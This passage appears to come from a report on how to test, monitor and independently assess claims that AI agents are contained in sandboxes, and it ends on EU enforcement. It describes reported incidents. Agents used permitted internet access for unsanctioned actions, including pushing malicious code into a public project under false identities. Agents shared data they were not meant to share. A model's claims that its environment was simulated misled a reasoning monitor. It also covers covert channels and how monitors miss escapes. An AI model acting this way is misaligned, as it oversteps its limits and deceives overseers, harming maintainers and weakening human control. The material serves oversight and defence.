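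An operator can also control a system's output without predicting it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general checker exists, but describe a filter that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. This works for any model that is certain to finish its answer, as long as somebody can specify which outputs are acceptable. That is fairly easy for a firewall, which needs only a list of permitted addresses. It is much harder to specify rules that exclude hidden messages, since an answer can follow every stated rule and still carry one.

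Gumbau Mezquita, who is more pessimistic about verifying advanced AI in general, notes that the impossibility results concern what a program does, while facts about how it is built, such as the length of its description, can be checked. Whether a machine contains a network card is likewise a fact about how it is built, and doesn't depend on which program it runs. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a proof about a system's behaviour may no longer hold once the system modifies itself. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping the parts that enforce the boundary where the agent cannot change them.

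The theorem matters when a supplier offers a tool that scans an agent's code for leaks. If the supplier says the tool accepts any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, the claim is false. A real tool must restrict the programs it accepts, sometimes fail to reach a verdict, or make mistakes. The reviewer should ask which of these applies, and what the operator does with a program the tool cannot classify.

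## Keeping the evidence current and reporting it

A clean test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. The result becomes less reliable over time even if nobody changes the firewall, because other people update the services the sandbox depends on, researchers report new flaws, and developers replace the model with a more capable one.

### Why a test result expires

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) set out a way to judge evidence from test environments. They warn that evidence decays when software defaults, cloud services or other parts of a set-up change from the version tested. Testers can slow this by keeping version numbers, hashes and scripts. But hashes reveal only changes to the operator's own files. If an outside package mirror starts forwarding a new kind of request after an update, the sandbox gains an outbound channel while the hashes stay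 the same.

A test result can become outdated when a flaw is made public, even if the system hasn't changed. The flaw was there on the day of the test, but the tester missed it and few people knew how to use it. Once a description of the flaw is public, an agent's training data may include it, so the agent may have information about the flaw even in a sandbox with no internet access.

Models also change, and can do so within a single training run. In its *Incident Report* about an evaluation in July 2026, AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. The agents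 that built a new message board on 8 July had trained while the earlier one was in use.

A new model doesn't change the result of a scripted probe, but an older model's failure to escape is poor evidence that its successor would also fail. The operator therefore has to repeat escape tests that use a model more often than scripted probes.

### Events that call for a new test

| Event | What to repeat |
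|---|---|
| A hash in the claim's list changes | The inspection list and all the probes |
| A permitted service gets an update, a new feature or a new operator | The four questions about that service, with markers to show where data goes |
| Someone publishes a flaw in any component | A version check, then the full probes after the repair |
| The operator repairs a service | Tests of the whole service, not just the repaired path |
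| A new model or training checkpoint arrives, or the agent gets more tools or time | The model's supervised attempt to escape |
| The task or prompt changes | The check that the agent can solve the task by permitted means |
| The same secret will be present in more runs than planned | The calculation of the tolerable leak rate |
| An alert or outage has no clear explanation | Everything, with the runs stopped until somebody finds the cause |

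Retesting only the old route after a repair would have missed the separate flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July. The operator should also set a maximum age for each result, because nobody will notice every event in the table.

### Probers and tripwires

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes regular automated testing of its research environments. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to check the environments' security and look for flaws in software, supporting services and configuration. The testing began with OpenAI's existing security teams, and the company is working towards having AI agents attack the environments continuously. It is also adding automated probers, which regularly check whether controls still work, and tripwires based on deception. A typical tripwire is a false password that no legitimate program has reason to use, so any attempt to use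 it raises an alarm.

Startup probes can miss a path that opens later, which matters when a run lasts 34 hours. Suppose a prober runs every *T* hours and detects an open path with probability *s* each time. If a path opens at a random moment and stays open, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, the average delay before detection is

*T*(1/*s* − 1/2).

With *s* = 0.9, an hourly prober takes about 37 minutes on average to detect a path that stays open, and a daily one takes nearly 15 hours. If the path is open for only ten minutes, the hourly prober has just a 15 percent chance of detecting it.

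A tripwire doesn't depend on this timing, but it detects only an agent that touches it, and a capable agent may recognise a decoy. OpenAI's plan gives no interval or detection rate for either measure, so it is evidence of what OpenAI intends to do but not of how well the measures work.

Under the plan, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something in the models' reasoning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they should pause the activity. That would be much better than the response in June, when the run continued.

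### What monitoring can add

A probe tests whether a path is open, and a monitor records what uses it. AISI's incident shows why a tester needs both, because no probe of the boundary would have revealed the problem.

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

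They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents used a connection that was meant to be open, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. The mistake was assuming that they would use it only for downloads.

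Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

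AISI acknowledges that general network monitoring raised the alarm after the fact, and that it had no dedicated monitor watching the evaluation in real time. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so some may have preceded the alarm by days. The alarm also depended on the agent's use of Tor. Similar actions over an ordinary web connection might have looked like the downloads that AISI allowed. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations in real time and to require a specific justification for internet access.

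A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning can also be misled by what the model writes. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its own incidents. Those that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it was misled by the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated. A record of packets to unlisted addresses doesn't depend on what the model writes, so an operator should keep one alongside any monitor that reads the reasoning.

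### Searching old records

When prevention and live monitoring both fail, a developer can still search its records. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August because the AI agents running its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

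A search like this can prove that an isolation claim was false, identify the affected runs and show whom to notify. It provides much weaker evidence that a claim was true. A transcript records what passed between the model and its tools, so it may omit traffic from a program that the agent left running in the background. It would also miss most covert channels. The initial scan removed 98 percent of the transcripts, so Claude would not have seen any incident that left no recognisable address. Anthropic's conclusion also does not rule out less serious incidents.

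Finding the four known incidents again is a weak positive control. Even if they were a fair sample, finding all four would put the lower bound on the search's sensitivity at only about 47 percent. They were probably easier to find than unknown incidents, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A developer could get a better estimate by hiding invented incidents among the records without telling the people who design the search.

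Searching late also delays everything that follows, including reporting. As The Next Web pointed out, legal duties to report an incident begin when the company knows about it, and few other developers could carry out a search this large. A smaller developer would do better to keep a compact log of each run's outside connections and check it daily.

### A one-page report

The final report should make clear what was tested, how well the test worked and what remains unknown. The following example is for the hypothetical exercise described earlier, and all its results are invented.

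| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 to 14 March, no program inside the boundary can deliver a packet to any outside address except the harness. No program can pass more than one bit every 3.4 hours by other means to anyone on the internet or to another program on the same host. Both limits hold even if the agent tries to get around them. |
| Boundary | The machine that runs the agent's code and five simulated company machines |
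| Permitted flow | Up to 100 kilobytes of text per command, to the harness |
| Configuration | Hashes of the machine image, firewall rules and host software attached; no mismatch before any of 400 runs |
| Tests | Forbidden probes from all six machines at the start of each run and every hour after that, with an observer outside; none crossed. Two testers with full access to the settings spent 40 hours looking for a way out and found none. |
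| Sensitivity | Ordinary connections: 59 of 59 planted leaks noticed, so at least 95 percent. Name lookups: 20 of 20, so at least 86 percent. |
| Known leak rates | Runs that start with an open path: at most 0.8 percent for ordinary connections and 0.9 percent for name lookups, each with 90 percent confidence. Covert channels: not measured. |
| Assumptions | The processor works as documented. The hypervisor has no flaw that the agent could find but the testers did not. Faults at startup occur independently from run to run. |
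| Untested routes | Timing and other signals between programs on the same host; messages hidden in the permitted text |
| Expiry | 14 March, or the first event that calls for a new test |
| Testers | The supplier's staff ran the tests; an outside assessor chose the planted leaks and graded the evidence |

The leak rates come from the rule of three, adjusted for sensitivity, so they cover only accidental faults. For deliberate escape, the reader has to rely on the testers' 40 hours of work, which is not much support for a claim about an agent that could work for 34 hours in each of 400 runs.

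### The weakest-link rule

A page like this still leaves the reader to decide how much the evidence supports the claim as a whole. Singh and colleagues propose that the reviewer list everything whose failure would be enough to defeat the claim, then grade each item. Strong means that the evidence includes documented measurements and records that others can check. Moderate means that the control is plausible but the testing, replication or records are incomplete. Weak means that the evidence is partial or indirect, and Absent means that the necessary evidence does not exist. The reviewer treats "unclear" as Absent.

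The support for claim *D* is then at most

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*),

where *e*(*d*) is the grade for item *d* and the minimum runs over all the items on the list. For the example, the grades might be:

| What the claim depends on | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The running system matches the hashes | Strong | Checked before every run, with records |
| The firewall blocks ordinary connections | Strong | Probes from every machine, an outside observer and 59 planted leaks |
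| The firewall blocks name lookups | Moderate | The same probes, but only 20 planted leaks |
| The agent cannot break through the hypervisor | Moderate | One search that nobody has repeated |
| Covert channels stay below the limit | Absent | No measurement |

The claim as written is therefore graded Absent, despite 400 runs without a leak. Another thousand probes of ordinary connections wouldn't change that grade. The developer can either measure the covert channels or remove that limit from the claim. The remaining claim, about packets, would be Moderate, and both Moderate items would have to improve before its grade could rise. Singh and colleagues don't allow a reviewer to drop an item because its grade is inconvenient, so the claim itself has to change. Someone who needs to protect a 128-bit key would then see that the narrower claim doesn't cover all the ways the key could leak.

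Under the same rule, the claim for Irregular's exercises would have been graded Absent. The virtual machines might have earned a good grade, but the only public evidence that the network was closed was a sentence in the prompt, so that item would have been Absent.

This grade is an upper limit, not a probability. If five items each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Strong grades on every item do not prove the claim. The grades also depend on judgement, and the researchers graded their own examples. It would be sensible for two people to grade an isolation report separately and publish any disagreement.

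### Who should judge the evidence

The developer has the best access to the system and can test it before every run, but it has a strong interest in the result. A hired tester may be more independent, depending on the contract. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Readers had no way to check whether OpenAI had removed anything unfavourable.

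Outside testers have also often arrived late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, was then seeking a role as an embedded assessor, an outside assessor who works inside the company. Its argument still holds for isolation claims, because a test of the finished model would not cover the sandboxes used in training.

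In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it cannot veto publication.

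OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months with limited access. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help readers judge what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

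Critics compared these terms with the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not fulfil the promise.

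For an isolation claim, the scope of an assessor's work matters more than the assessor's title. Apollo and Transluce are mainly examining how models behave and how well OpenAI evaluates that behaviour, so their involvement isn't evidence that anyone has tested the network boundary. To judge the claim, an assessor would need the running configuration, the network logs, past alerts, and permission to plant leaks without warning the people who monitor the system.

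It is probably best for the developer to run the frequent probes and for an outside assessor to choose the planted leaks, check the records and assign the grades. Some redaction is reasonable, because a detailed account of an open flaw could help an attacker. But the assessor should always be free to publish the grade, the list of untested routes and the fact that the developer redacted something. Without the assessor's grade, a public reader would have to treat the hidden evidence as Absent.

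METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and is discussing a review of AISI's incidents. A blind spot in its methods could affect all of this work, so a developer making a high-stakes claim should have a second organisation repeat at least some of the tests.

### The European Commission's inquiries

A regulator can demand evidence that a developer would not volunteer. The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. MLex (2026) reported in September that the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the requests covered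 security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

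The European Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations as early as December, or possibly in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

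It is unclear whether the Act covers these tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act doesn't specify whether that includes a supposedly contained test that reaches real systems by accident. Some lawyers argue that both incidents are exempt because they happened during testing.

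The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. OpenAI's case would test this interpretation, because the model that did most of the hacking was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would give another basis for action.

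Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty" and the law would need updating if the exemption proved too broad. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, developers cannot be sure whether EU law requires them to assess the isolation of models they use only for internal research.
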